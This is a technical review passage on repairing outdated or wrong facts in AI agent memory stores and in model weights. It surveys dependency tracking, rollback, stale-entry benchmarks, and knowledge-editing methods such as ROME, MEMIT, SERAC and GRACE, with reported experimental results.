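Testing and storing together produced a larger gain than the two partial versions combined. The last row shows that even a tested correction can do harm when applied to the wrong task. The condition for reuse reduced the share of used records that did harm from 34.2% to 11.8% on tasks that looked like the original but needed a different answer, such as a request for people strictly over 18.

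The method still made the agent fail some tasks that it could do alone. Of 120 formal verification tasks, in which the agent must prove that a program meets its specification, the agent solved 17 only with memory and 11 only without it.

COUNTERMEM needs a state it can copy and an automatic check. For the database tasks, that check compared the results with a known correct answer, which an agent in real use wouldn't have. *Experience Memory Graph* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids running trial edits by comparing failed runs with an expert's successful ones and storing the changes that turn one into the other, but it needs those expert runs.

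A tested correction can also go out of date when a tool or database changes. Pu and colleagues kept the store fixed during their final tests and left detecting stale records to future work.

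## Repairing entries that depended on a changed fact

All the corrections described so far change only the wrong entry. By then the agent may have used it to write other entries, which the correction leaves unchanged.

Suppose a hospital agent reads a pharmacy record and saves the fact that a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner. It uses the fact to write a summary of her treatment, then uses the summary to write a handoff list for the next shift. A day later the pharmacy withdraws the record because a clerk had filed another patient's prescription under her name. The software deletes the record, but the saved fact, the summary and the list still mention warfarin.

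The fact, the summary and the list are derived entries, which the agent computed or inferred from other entries or documents. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) describes a similar case in which no attack took place. The record was authentic when the agent read it, so it passed every check when the agent wrote to memory.

Many memory systems don't follow the links from a changed fact to the entries that depend on it. Orogat notes that Zep can invalidate outdated links only one at a time. When a project's deadline moves, for example, Zep doesn't re-check the meetings and team assignments connected to it.

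*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from outdated conclusions, using an agent that answered questions about invented companies and ports and saved its conclusions to memory. After the researchers corrected a source fact, the agent answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly with the outdated conclusion still in memory, and 99.6% with it removed.

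### Keeping the reasons for each entry

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief when no valid reason for it remains. Chae and colleagues count it among the early methods for passing updates along recorded dependencies.

An example with four entries shows how this works. Aspirin is risky for someone who takes warfarin or is allergic to aspirin.

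| Entry | Recorded reasons | After the pharmacy withdraws its record |
|---|---|---|
| A. Pharmacy record: warfarin | The pharmacy | Goes |
| B. Allergy record: aspirin | The allergy clinic | Stays |
| C. "The patient takes warfarin" | A | Goes, because A was its only reason |
| D. "Don't give aspirin" | Either B or C | Stays, because B still supports it |

A system that deleted every entry that depended on A would also delete the aspirin warning, which the patient still needs because of the allergy record. If the clinic later withdraws that record too, no reason for the warning remains, and it is deleted.

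The reasons also mustn't be circular. Suppose the agent writes a summary from entry C, reads the summary a week later, and records it as a second reason for C. The summary and C now seem to support each other, so both would remain in memory even if the pharmacy record were removed. To avoid this, a system should count only reasons that trace back to a source that is still valid.

### Withdrawing everything, then choosing what to rebuild

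Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, apply recorded dependencies to agent memory. Their system, MemoRepair, takes every dependent entry out of use before it tries to repair any of them. Suppose the pharmacy sends a corrected record with a different dose:

1. MemoRepair follows the recorded links from the old record to the fact, the summary and the handoff list. It withdraws all of them, so the agent can't retrieve them while the repair runs.
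2. It picks a way to rebuild each entry, such as repeating a calculation or having a model rewrite a text from the sources that remain. An entry without enough remaining support stays withdrawn.
3. It decides which entries are worth rebuilding.
4. It rebuilds those entries in order, tests them, and returns an entry to use only if it passes and the rebuilt entries it relies on have passed too.

For the third step, each entry $i$ has a value $w_i$ and a repair cost $c_i$. MemoRepair sets $x_i$ to 1 if it will rebuild the entry and 0 if it won't, and maximises

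$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \qquad \text{subject to } x_i \leq x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. The condition prevents the system from rebuilding the handoff list without the summary it draws on.

With invented values and costs, and the paper's setting of $\lambda$ = 0.3, the choice might look like this:

| Entry | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
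|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 0.2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Summary | 0.5 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Handoff list | 1.0 | 1 | +0.7 |

Neither the fact nor the summary is worth rebuilding on its own, but the list depends on both, and the total for all three is +0.5, so MemoRepair rebuilds them all. If the summary cost 5 to rebuild, the total would be −0.4 and all three would stay out of use.

A real store can have many overlapping chains, so trying every combination would take too long. Zhao and colleagues show that the problem is equivalent to finding a minimum cut, the lowest-weight set of links whose removal separates two points in a network. Fast exact methods exist for that problem.

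MemoRepair was tested on records from two benchmarks, ToolBench for tool use and MemoryArena for long tasks. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, but that follows from its design as long as the links are complete. It also restored 91% to 94% as many entries as a system that tried to rebuild everything, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

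However, MemoRepair did not restore most of the affected entries. After corrections in ToolBench, it restored 45.1% of the entries it considered repairable. After deletions in MemoryArena, it restored only 5.1%, because many entries there couldn't exist without the deleted source. The paper's task score counts missing and outdated entries, so it doesn't measure how well an agent would work with so many entries missing.

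The method is very sensitive to missing links, because a single gap near the start of a chain can hide everything after it. Removing 1% of the links at random left 17.7% of the affected entries in use, and removing 5% left 61.8%.

### Replaying only the affected steps

Withdrawing entries doesn't fix a task that has already gone wrong. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failed task and a faulty memory that someone has already identified. Its method, dependency-guided rollback, needs a log of the memories, statements and tool results the agent used at each step.

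Suppose a travel agent program books a flight and orders a vegetarian meal, because its store holds another passenger's preference. The repair goes as follows:

1. The method traces the recorded links forward from the faulty memory. It reaches the meal plan, the meal order and the final answer. The flight search happened later than the memory lookup but didn't use the preference, so it isn't suspect.
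2. It keeps any plan or statement that also has evidence from outside the affected group. Entries inside the group can't vouch for one another, which prevents circular support.
3. It deletes the faulty memory. It also sets aside unsupported entries derived from that memory if they still contain its particular details.
4. It reruns only the affected steps that could change the final answer, and writes a new answer.

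The method can't undo an action in the outside world. Rerunning the meal order is safe only if the airline's system lets the program cancel or replace the first order.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks with planted memory errors. After repairing the store, they asked the last question again to see whether the error came back.

| Method | Correct new answer | Of those, wrong again later | Model calls |
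|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| A model judges what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Rollback, affected steps only | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Rollback, rerunning nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Rollback with selective replay corrected the most answers, but it produced a lasting correction in about 63% of all tasks, compared with 68% for the model's judgement and 78% for the broad rerun. The errors that returned came mainly from stale entries, where 78.1% of the repaired answers went wrong again.

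The test also provides little evidence about derived entries. The method examined 143 of them, judged that 141 had independent support, and set none aside. Its results therefore come mostly from deleting the faulty memory and redoing the work. On 50 tasks adapted from a different benchmark, usually with several faults each, the method recovered 68.0% of the answers, compared with 54.0% for the next-best method.

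### When one remaining reason isn't enough

The support check in rollback keeps an entry if at least one of its sources is untouched. That works for the aspirin warning, because the allergy alone justifies it. But suppose the agent also wrote "Ask the surgeon when to stop warfarin", because the patient takes warfarin and has an operation on Friday. If she doesn't take warfarin, the note is wrong, but the check would keep it because the operation is still on.

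Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their example, a plan sets both a destination and a budget but is kept because there is evidence for the destination alone. Chae and colleagues adapted the check for a test in which each conclusion depended on two or four entries. The check repaired nothing, because every conclusion still had at least one unchanged source. They left out other parts of the rollback method, so this result applies only to the check.

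Their alternative is to record a *certificate* for each conclusion, a set of reasons that guarantees it whatever the other facts are. The aspirin warning has two reasons, and either is a certificate on its own, while the surgery note needs both of its reasons. If a company raises an alert when at least two of its four suppliers are late, any two late suppliers form a certificate for the alert.

The store keeps links to a conclusion only from the reasons in its certificate. If none of those reasons changes, the conclusion still holds. If one does, the agent recomputes the conclusion from all the current facts, including those outside the old certificate. Chae and colleagues proved that this keeps every conclusion consistent with the current source facts, as long as the rules stay the same and the agent calculates correctly.

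Recording a reason only if the conclusion would change when that reason alone is false can miss important links. For example, if an alert requires at least two late suppliers and three are listed as late, correcting any one of them leaves the alert valid, so none of the three is recorded as a reason. After two corrections the alert is wrong, but the store has no link leading to it.

The researchers compared these approaches in 50 simulated episodes, each at three lengths of reasoning. These are the results with DeepSeek as the agent's model:

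| Repair method | Conclusions recomputed per run | Wrong final answers per run |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 0.47 |
| Withdraw all dependants, recompute none | 0 | 0.65 |
| Links found by changing one reason at a time | 2.7 | 0.12 |
| Links from a certificate | 4.7 | 0.00 |
| Links chosen by a language model | 6.0 | 0.00 |
| All links | 10.8 | 0.00 |

Withdrawing every dependent conclusion without replacing any was worse than leaving the errors in place. Only about a quarter of those conclusions had become wrong, so most of the ones withdrawn were still useful.

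Having a separate model choose the links reduced recomputation, but it used about 101,000 tokens per run to save about 2,500. Software can record the links as the agent works, using far fewer tokens, if the rules are explicit enough to compute a certificate.

The savings also depend on entries having more than one reason to support them. In MemoryAgentBench's multi-hop questions, where each answer leads to the next lookup, nearly every dependent entry changed when an earlier fact did, so almost none could be skipped.

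### Withdrawn entries that the store still returns

Marking an entry as withdrawn protects the agent only if the search excludes marked entries. Graphiti's default search, as described earlier, returns invalidated links alongside valid ones. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested what agents do when they retrieve withdrawn entries.

In one study, five memory systems received an old policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one prohibited this. An agent then had to decide whether to approve a release. The study covered nine scenarios and nine models.

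Graphiti returned the withdrawn policy by default, and Mem0 returned it when the researchers turned off its usual filter. Both ranked it above its replacement in every scenario. With these two systems, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. They never took it when the store filtered out withdrawn entries.

Telling the model to disregard superseded policies lowered the rate only to 37.2%. The model received the text of both policies without their dates or status, so it had little basis for choosing between them. Instructions that explicitly prohibited the action seemed to help more. Agents took the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials when a rule prohibited it, compared with 86.7% in the three policy scenarios without such a rule, though the scenarios also differed in other ways.

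In those trials the researchers had marked the old policy themselves. When they instead gave the systems ordinary text about the change, Mem0, LangMem and the open-source memory engine cognee did not mark the old policy as withdrawn in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti did so in four and Zep in six, but Zep doesn't pass the mark on to applications, so they can't filter by it.

Shen and colleagues then built a guard that sits between the store and the agent. It removes entries marked as withdrawn, and when two entries conflict, it removes the older one. An early version estimated which was older from the order of the search results. With one store, it removed the current policy and kept the old one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. If the later version can't determine which entry is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

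The guard did better than the store's own filter where Mem0 had failed to mark the old policy, with no unsafe actions in 810 trials. It was less useful with Zep, where it reduced unsafe actions from 364 to 315. It can also remove current facts that only appear to conflict.

### Changes that nobody announces

These methods begin when a person or program reports a change. In ordinary conversation, a user may imply that an old entry is wrong without saying so. For example, a user who mentions "setting up utilities in my new Austin apartment" probably no longer lives in Seattle.

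That example comes from *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026), which uses STALE, a benchmark from May 2026 with 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier memory without openly contradicting it. Some conflicts are direct, like the one between the two cities. Others are propagated, meaning that a change to one fact undermines another. For example, the move to Austin would also make the memory "swims before work at the pool near home" doubtful, though the user has said nothing about swimming.

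STALE asks about each scenario in three ways, which makes 1,200 questions. For the move to Austin, they could be:

- **State resolution:** "Do I still live in Seattle?"
- **Premise resistance:** "Which Seattle gym should I join near my apartment?" The assistant should notice that the question rests on the old address.
- **Implicit policy adaptation:** "Plan a relaxed Saturday for me." The assistant should plan for Austin without a reminder.

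The best model in the benchmark's first evaluation answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The benchmark's developers also built CUPMem, a prototype that settles conflicts when it writes to memory and searches for other entries that a change might affect. Sun and He report that CUPMem scored 91% on state resolution but only 32% on implicit policy adaptation. In 67.8% of those failures, the updated information was visible to the model.

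One cause, according to Sun and He, is that existing checkers look for false statements in a draft answer, but a Saturday plan can depend on the user living in Seattle without stating it. Their checkers found 44% to 100% of the outdated assumptions when the question or answer expressed them, but only 6% to 38% in open-ended answers.

Their system, StateAuditor, also starts from the facts that have changed and checks whether the draft fits each new value. A model proposes a change, such as Seattle to Austin, and quotes the evidence for both cities. Ordinary code then checks that at least 80% of each quotation's content words match a single entry, and that the evidence for Austin is newer. If both checks pass, the change can trigger a rewrite of the draft. The code can't check whether the new statement replaces the old one, so the model still has to judge that.

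StateAuditor scored 73.6% on STALE, compared with 68.6% for the researchers' earlier version. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls scored 69.2%, so most of the gain seems to come from proposing and checking changes. However, the system showed no gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios. It also repairs the model's drafted answer but leaves the outdated entry in the store.

Many systems fail before this stage because they never find the new information. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed four memory benchmarks, including STALE, and found that 47.4% to 66.1% of all cases had both missing evidence and a wrong answer. Sun and He's own search retrieved the old and new statements together in only 58% of the STALE scenarios.

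### Repairing the memory or reading the sources again

An agent can avoid outdated summaries by not keeping any and reading the current documents for every task. Chu compared this with memory repair, using public intensive-care records and two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In the main test, a patient's file included another patient's pharmacy record, which the hospital later withdrew.

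- **Re-reading** puts all the current documents in the context each time.
- **A cache** keeps the facts extracted from each document and redoes the extraction only for a changed document.
- **Rebuilding** recomputes every fact and summary after a change.
- **Local repair** recomputes only the entries downstream of the change.

These are the average numbers of tokens Qwen used for each of 20 patients whose records Chu held back from development. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

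| Method | Building the memory | Repairing it | Three uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | 0 | 0 | 1,827 | 1,827 |
| Cache | 1,811 | 0 | 2,318 | 4,129 |
| Rebuilding | 3,351 | 2,856 | 3,511 | 9,717 |
| Local repair | 3,347 | 509 | 3,519 | 7,375 |

As intended, the repair step in local repair used fewer tokens than rebuilding. It took less than a fifth as many, and in the development tests between a tenth and a fifth as many. But the whole process still used four times as many tokens as re-reading. With both models, every method that kept a memory used at least twice as many tokens as re-reading.

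Using the memory more often wouldn't have helped, because the records were so short that the extracted facts and summaries took up more space than the documents. Memory pays only if each use costs less than re-reading. Let $F$ be the extra cost of building and repairing the memory, and let $u_{\text{read}}$ and $u_{\text{mem}}$ be the costs of one use. If $u_{\text{mem}}$ is lower, memory breaks even after

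$$k = \frac{F}{u_{\text{read}} - u_{\text{mem}}}$$

uses. If $F$ is 20,000 tokens and each use takes 6,000 tokens instead of 10,000, that is five uses.

Chu then lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens by adding laboratory results and nursing charts. Memory became cheaper than re-reading the full records after 2 to 14 uses. Part of that saving came from lost information, because in the two longest settings, 225 of the 520 attempts to extract facts from the added documents stopped at the output limit.

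The task was to list the patient's medications using only pharmacy documents as sources. Re-reading just those documents used the fewest resources at every length tested. At 10,000 tokens, it used about 5% of the resources needed to re-read the whole record. This advantage depends on knowing which documents are relevant, and Chu didn't test records in which the relevant part grows long. Only six patients had enough data to test the longest length.

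Prompt caching, a discount for text that the model has just processed, would also favour re-reading. If repeated text were billed at a tenth of the normal price, none of the three memory methods would have been cheaper than full re-reading over 20 uses with Qwen.

All four methods kept the withdrawn drug off the medication list in all 288 uses because each removed the record and anything derived from it. They differed more when Chu replaced a prescription with one for twice the strength. In a development test with 13 patients, re-reading gave the new strength for all 13 with both models, while rebuilding and local repair gave it for 8 or 9. A version that left the old derived entries in place never gave the new strength and gave the old one for 8 of the 13 patients.

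The repair had worked in all 18 missed cases, because the new strength was in the model's context. The model left the prescription out of the list, and in 16 of those cases it had also left it out before the change. With re-reading, the model omitted other medications more often too, so re-reading's lead was smaller when the whole list had to be right.

Chu repeated the replacement test with groups of 8 and 11 patients, and none of the four main comparisons was statistically significant. The groups were too small to rule out a real difference. In a later exploratory run with a 32-billion-parameter model, re-reading did significantly better in two of three comparisons.

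## Editing facts held in the model's weights

Correcting the store changes only what the model reads. The model's weights may still hold an old version of the fact, learned in training. If the weights link Peter Sagan to Bora-Hansgrohe but the lookup returns "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", the model could answer with either team.

### How often the old fact comes back

Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TASK Memory*, measured this competition in five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They put a correct note in the context and asked about it. Of the questions a model answered with the outdated fact without the note, it still answered 4.9% to 46.3% with that fact when given the note, depending on the model and dataset.

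The note also caused errors on questions about other subjects. In 5.3% to 24.3% of cases where the model knew the answer to such a question, it gave the note's answer instead. For example, a model with the note about Sagan might name TotalEnergies as another cyclist's team.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. On average, the models gave the answer they had learned in training 24% of the time. Larger models did so more often, partly because the smallest models never knew some of the facts. Changing only the wording of the question changed the rate by as much as 95 percentage points.

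Stronger models usually follow the text in their context. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models a false sentence about a film, book or person and recorded how often they repeated it.

| Situation | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence appears alone | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| The model has already given its own answer | 84.0% | 85.1% |
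| The same, for the best-known third of facts | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| The prompt says to use the model's own knowledge | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The error may therefore be harder to correct if the assistant has already named the wrong team in the same conversation, much as the Minecraft agent's model repeated an action after seeing it fail.

Instructing a model to trust the store would help when an entry has been corrected but do harm when it is outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it.

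The weights can also hold both an outdated and a newer version of a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four open models gave the outdated answer even though other prompts could produce the newer one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases.

### ROME and MEMIT: changing the weights

One way to correct an error is to change the fact inside the model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an early method for this, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They scrambled the subject's name in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that the model could no longer give the right answer. They then restored the model's internal state one point at a time to see which points brought the answer back. Restoring the state had the most effect in the middle layers at the final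 token of the name, and in the last layers just before the answer.

ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in one of these layers as a table. A key $k$ is a vector that represents the subject, and $Wk$ is the value the layer returns for it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the subject's key $k_*$ and finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that solves

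$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the existing keys and values. The new fact has to come out exactly, while the old ones change as little as possible. It follows from ROME's solution that the value for any other key $k$ changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$ describes the keys the layer usually receives. The researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity matrix and drops out of the fraction. Then, if $k_*$ is (3, 4), a subject with the key (4, −3) gets none of the change, because the top of the fraction is 12 − 12 = 0. A subject with the key (4, 3) gets 24/25 of it. An edit can therefore also affect subjects with similar keys.

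*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together, while ROME inserts them one at a time. MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares fit to the old and new facts, and spreads the change over several layers. After a batch of 10,000 edits to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the new answer was the model's top prediction for 96.7% of the edited prompts. With ROME, the figure was 21.0% after 10,000 edits made one after another.

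### SERAC and GRACE: a memory beside the model

Other editors leave the weights unchanged and decide, for each input, whether an edit applies. SERAC, introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), keeps a list of edits and adds two small models, a scope classifier and a "counterfactual model". The classifier estimates the probability that each edit applies to a question. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, the counterfactual model answers using that edit. Otherwise the original model answers.

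The edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" should also change the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", which shares its subject but needs a different answer. On a test with such questions, SERAC answered 91.3% correctly. When the researchers retrieved the same edits and put them in the original model's prompt, that model answered only 27.8% correctly. The original model was T5-large, which is small and old compared with the models behind today's assistants, so the gap is weak evidence about them. Most of SERAC's errors on this test came from the classifier, which missed 14.5% of the harder questions whose answers an edit should have changed.

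GRACE stores its edits inside the model as keys, values and radii. In Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' *Aging with GRACE* (2022), a key is the vector $h$ that reaches a chosen layer when the model gets a question wrong. The value is a replacement output, trained to produce the right answer. For a new input, GRACE finds the nearest key $k_i$ and applies

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d(h, k_i) < \epsilon_i \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

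Here $d$ is distance, $\epsilon_i$ is the key's radius, and $f(h)$ is the layer's normal output.

Choosing GRACE's radius is like choosing between exact and semantic lookup, or setting a similarity threshold in a cache. In an invented example, the stored key comes from "Which team does Peter Sagan ride for?" The paraphrase "Who's Sagan riding for these days?" is at distance 2 from the key, and "Which team did Sagan ride for in 2018?" is at distance 1. With a radius of 0.5, GRACE misses the paraphrase, as an exact key would. Any radius large enough to include the paraphrase, such as 3, also includes the 2018 question, so GRACE wrongly gives the new team for 2018.

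GRACE adjusts the radii as edits arrive. If a new edit lands near an old key and has the same answer, GRACE widens the old key's radius. If the answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. Adding the 2018 question as an edit would leave both keys with a radius of 0.5, and the paraphrase would fall outside both. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' tests, larger starting radii worked better on unseen paraphrases but interfered more with other questions.

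### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers usually judge an edit by four measures. The questions below would test a change of Sagan's team from Bora-Hansgrohe to TotalEnergies.

| Measure | What it tests | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited prompt | "Peter Sagan rides for" | TotalEnergies |
| Generalisation | Paraphrases | "What is Sagan's team?" | TotalEnergies |
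| Locality | Unrelated facts | "What is the capital of Norway?" | Oslo, as before |
| Portability | Consequences of the edit | "Which country is Sagan's team from?" | France, not Germany |

Editing a fact often fails to change the model's answers about what follows from it. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that if GRACE changes the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often fail to apply facts edited into their weights when a question takes several steps to answer.

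An edit may not capture the meaning of the sentence it is based on. In an example from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), the edited model tended to answer "YY" whether the edit was "XX is YY" or "XX is not YY". The edit seems to have made "YY" a more likely answer without changing what the model treats as true.

### Realistic tests and many edits

Editing methods scored about 96% on reliability in older tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that six editing methods averaged 38.5% when the edited model had to answer ordinary questions by itself.

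The older tests helped the model in two ways. They replaced the model's earlier tokens with the correct ones as it wrote, so one error couldn't lead to another. They also cut the answer off at the correct answer's length. An edited model might name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then keep repeating the name, and still get a full score. In one comparison using Llama-3-8B, letting the model decide when to stop lowered ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8%.

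The researchers then made 1,000 edits in a row. These are the results for Llama-2-7B. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning (further training). MEND uses a trained network to predict weight changes, and WISE is another editor with a side memory.

| Editor | Correct after one edit | Correct after 1,000 edits | Unrelated facts preserved after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| MEND | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
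| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |

Fine-tuning kept many of the new answers but destroyed most of the unrelated ones. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer because it keeps its edits in a separate module, but its edits rarely produced a correct answer. This is partly because its keys match only a narrow range of inputs. Just adding task instructions before the question lowered its score on Llama-3-8B from 99.8% to 41.2% under otherwise lenient scoring. MEMIT was at a disadvantage because it is designed for large batches. It did much better when it made all the edits at once, but no editor tested in batches reached 30% after 1,000 edits.

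*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the damage to repeated updates, which gradually distort the main directions of the weight matrices. The model's general abilities depend on those directions, so the paper's method removes the parts of each update that interfere with them.

Newer editors keep working through many more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested its editor, StableEdit, on up to two million edits, while several older methods scored near zero on one model after at most 20,000. In its examples, *HiEdit* (2026) preserved early and recent edits after 20,000. But making several changes to one subject can still be difficult. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), the proposed editor's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40. The papers use different tests, so these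 figures can't be used to rank the editors.

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a test of more than 500,000 questions from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They found that two simpler methods, retrieval and continued fine-tuning combined with model merging, could outperform specialised editors.

### Engram Injection: keeping the old value for the past

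Replacing a fact in the weights creates the same problem as overwriting an entry, because the old value may still be correct for questions about the past. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tried to store both values in *Engram Injection*. They kept the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 fixed, trained small additional sets of weights called adapters on dated facts, and supplied the current time as a separate numerical input. If a user's preferred city changes from Boston to Seattle, the same question should produce Boston for a time before the change and Seattle for a time after it.

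On CounterFact, a set of deliberately altered facts, the edited model preferred the new value in 96% to 100% of cases for dates after the change. For the earlier date, it preferred the old value 99% of the time, as intended. The edits had some side effects, lowering the score for preserving held-out facts from 0.87 to 0.80.

These figures show only which of two answers the model assigned a higher probability. In a stricter test, the model had to write answers to 62 pairs of questions, each pair asking about a fact before and after it changed. The facts were seven days old, an age the researchers had excluded from training. With either version of the adapters, the model answered no pairs correctly. The original model answered 59 pairs correctly when given the full dated history, and all 62 when given four retrieved dated records. The stricter test used invented personal facts instead of CounterFact,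 so the scoring method alone may not explain the difference from the earlier figures.

The researchers had more success with deletion, using a separate design that stores memories in removable units. Removing a group of units lowered recall of the facts stored in them from 98% to 1%, while recall of the other facts stayed at 97%. They caution that related information might still be recoverable.

### Editing the weights or correcting the store

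| | Correcting the store | ROME and MEMIT | SERAC and GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People can read the entry | The weights hold no readable list of edits | SERAC's edits are text, and GRACE's are vectors |
| Reversal | Restore the old entry, if the store kept it | Reload a saved copy of the weights | Remove the edit |
| Reach | Questions for which the lookup returns the entry | Any prompt to that copy of the model | Questions that the classifier or radius matches |

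The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect because knowledge in weights is hard to audit, delete and update. A single old weight edit is especially hard to undo because later edits were calculated with it in place. Reloading a copy of the model from before that edit also loses the later ones.

A weight edit can be useful for a public fact because it affects everyone who uses that copy of the model and doesn't depend on a lookup. It would be a mistake for Mina's address, which would then be in weights that other people use. Many developers also can't access the weights of the model their agent runs on. Even if they could, editing them would leave the Leeds address in the store, and a strong model would probably follow the retrieved entry.

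Combining a weight edit with a correct note isn't necessarily safer. In *TASK Memory*, when Zhao and colleagues added a weight edit to the correct note, four of the five models gave the note's answer to unrelated questions more often, in up to 49% of cases. Their system keeps the fact as text and uses a small removable edit to recognise questions about it. It then adjusts the model's internal state so that the model follows the note on those questions and ignores it on others. Old facts came back in at most 1.5% of cases with every model and dataset. The weight edit also raised accuracy on multi-step questions by 7.5 percentage points but made little difference on single-fact questions.
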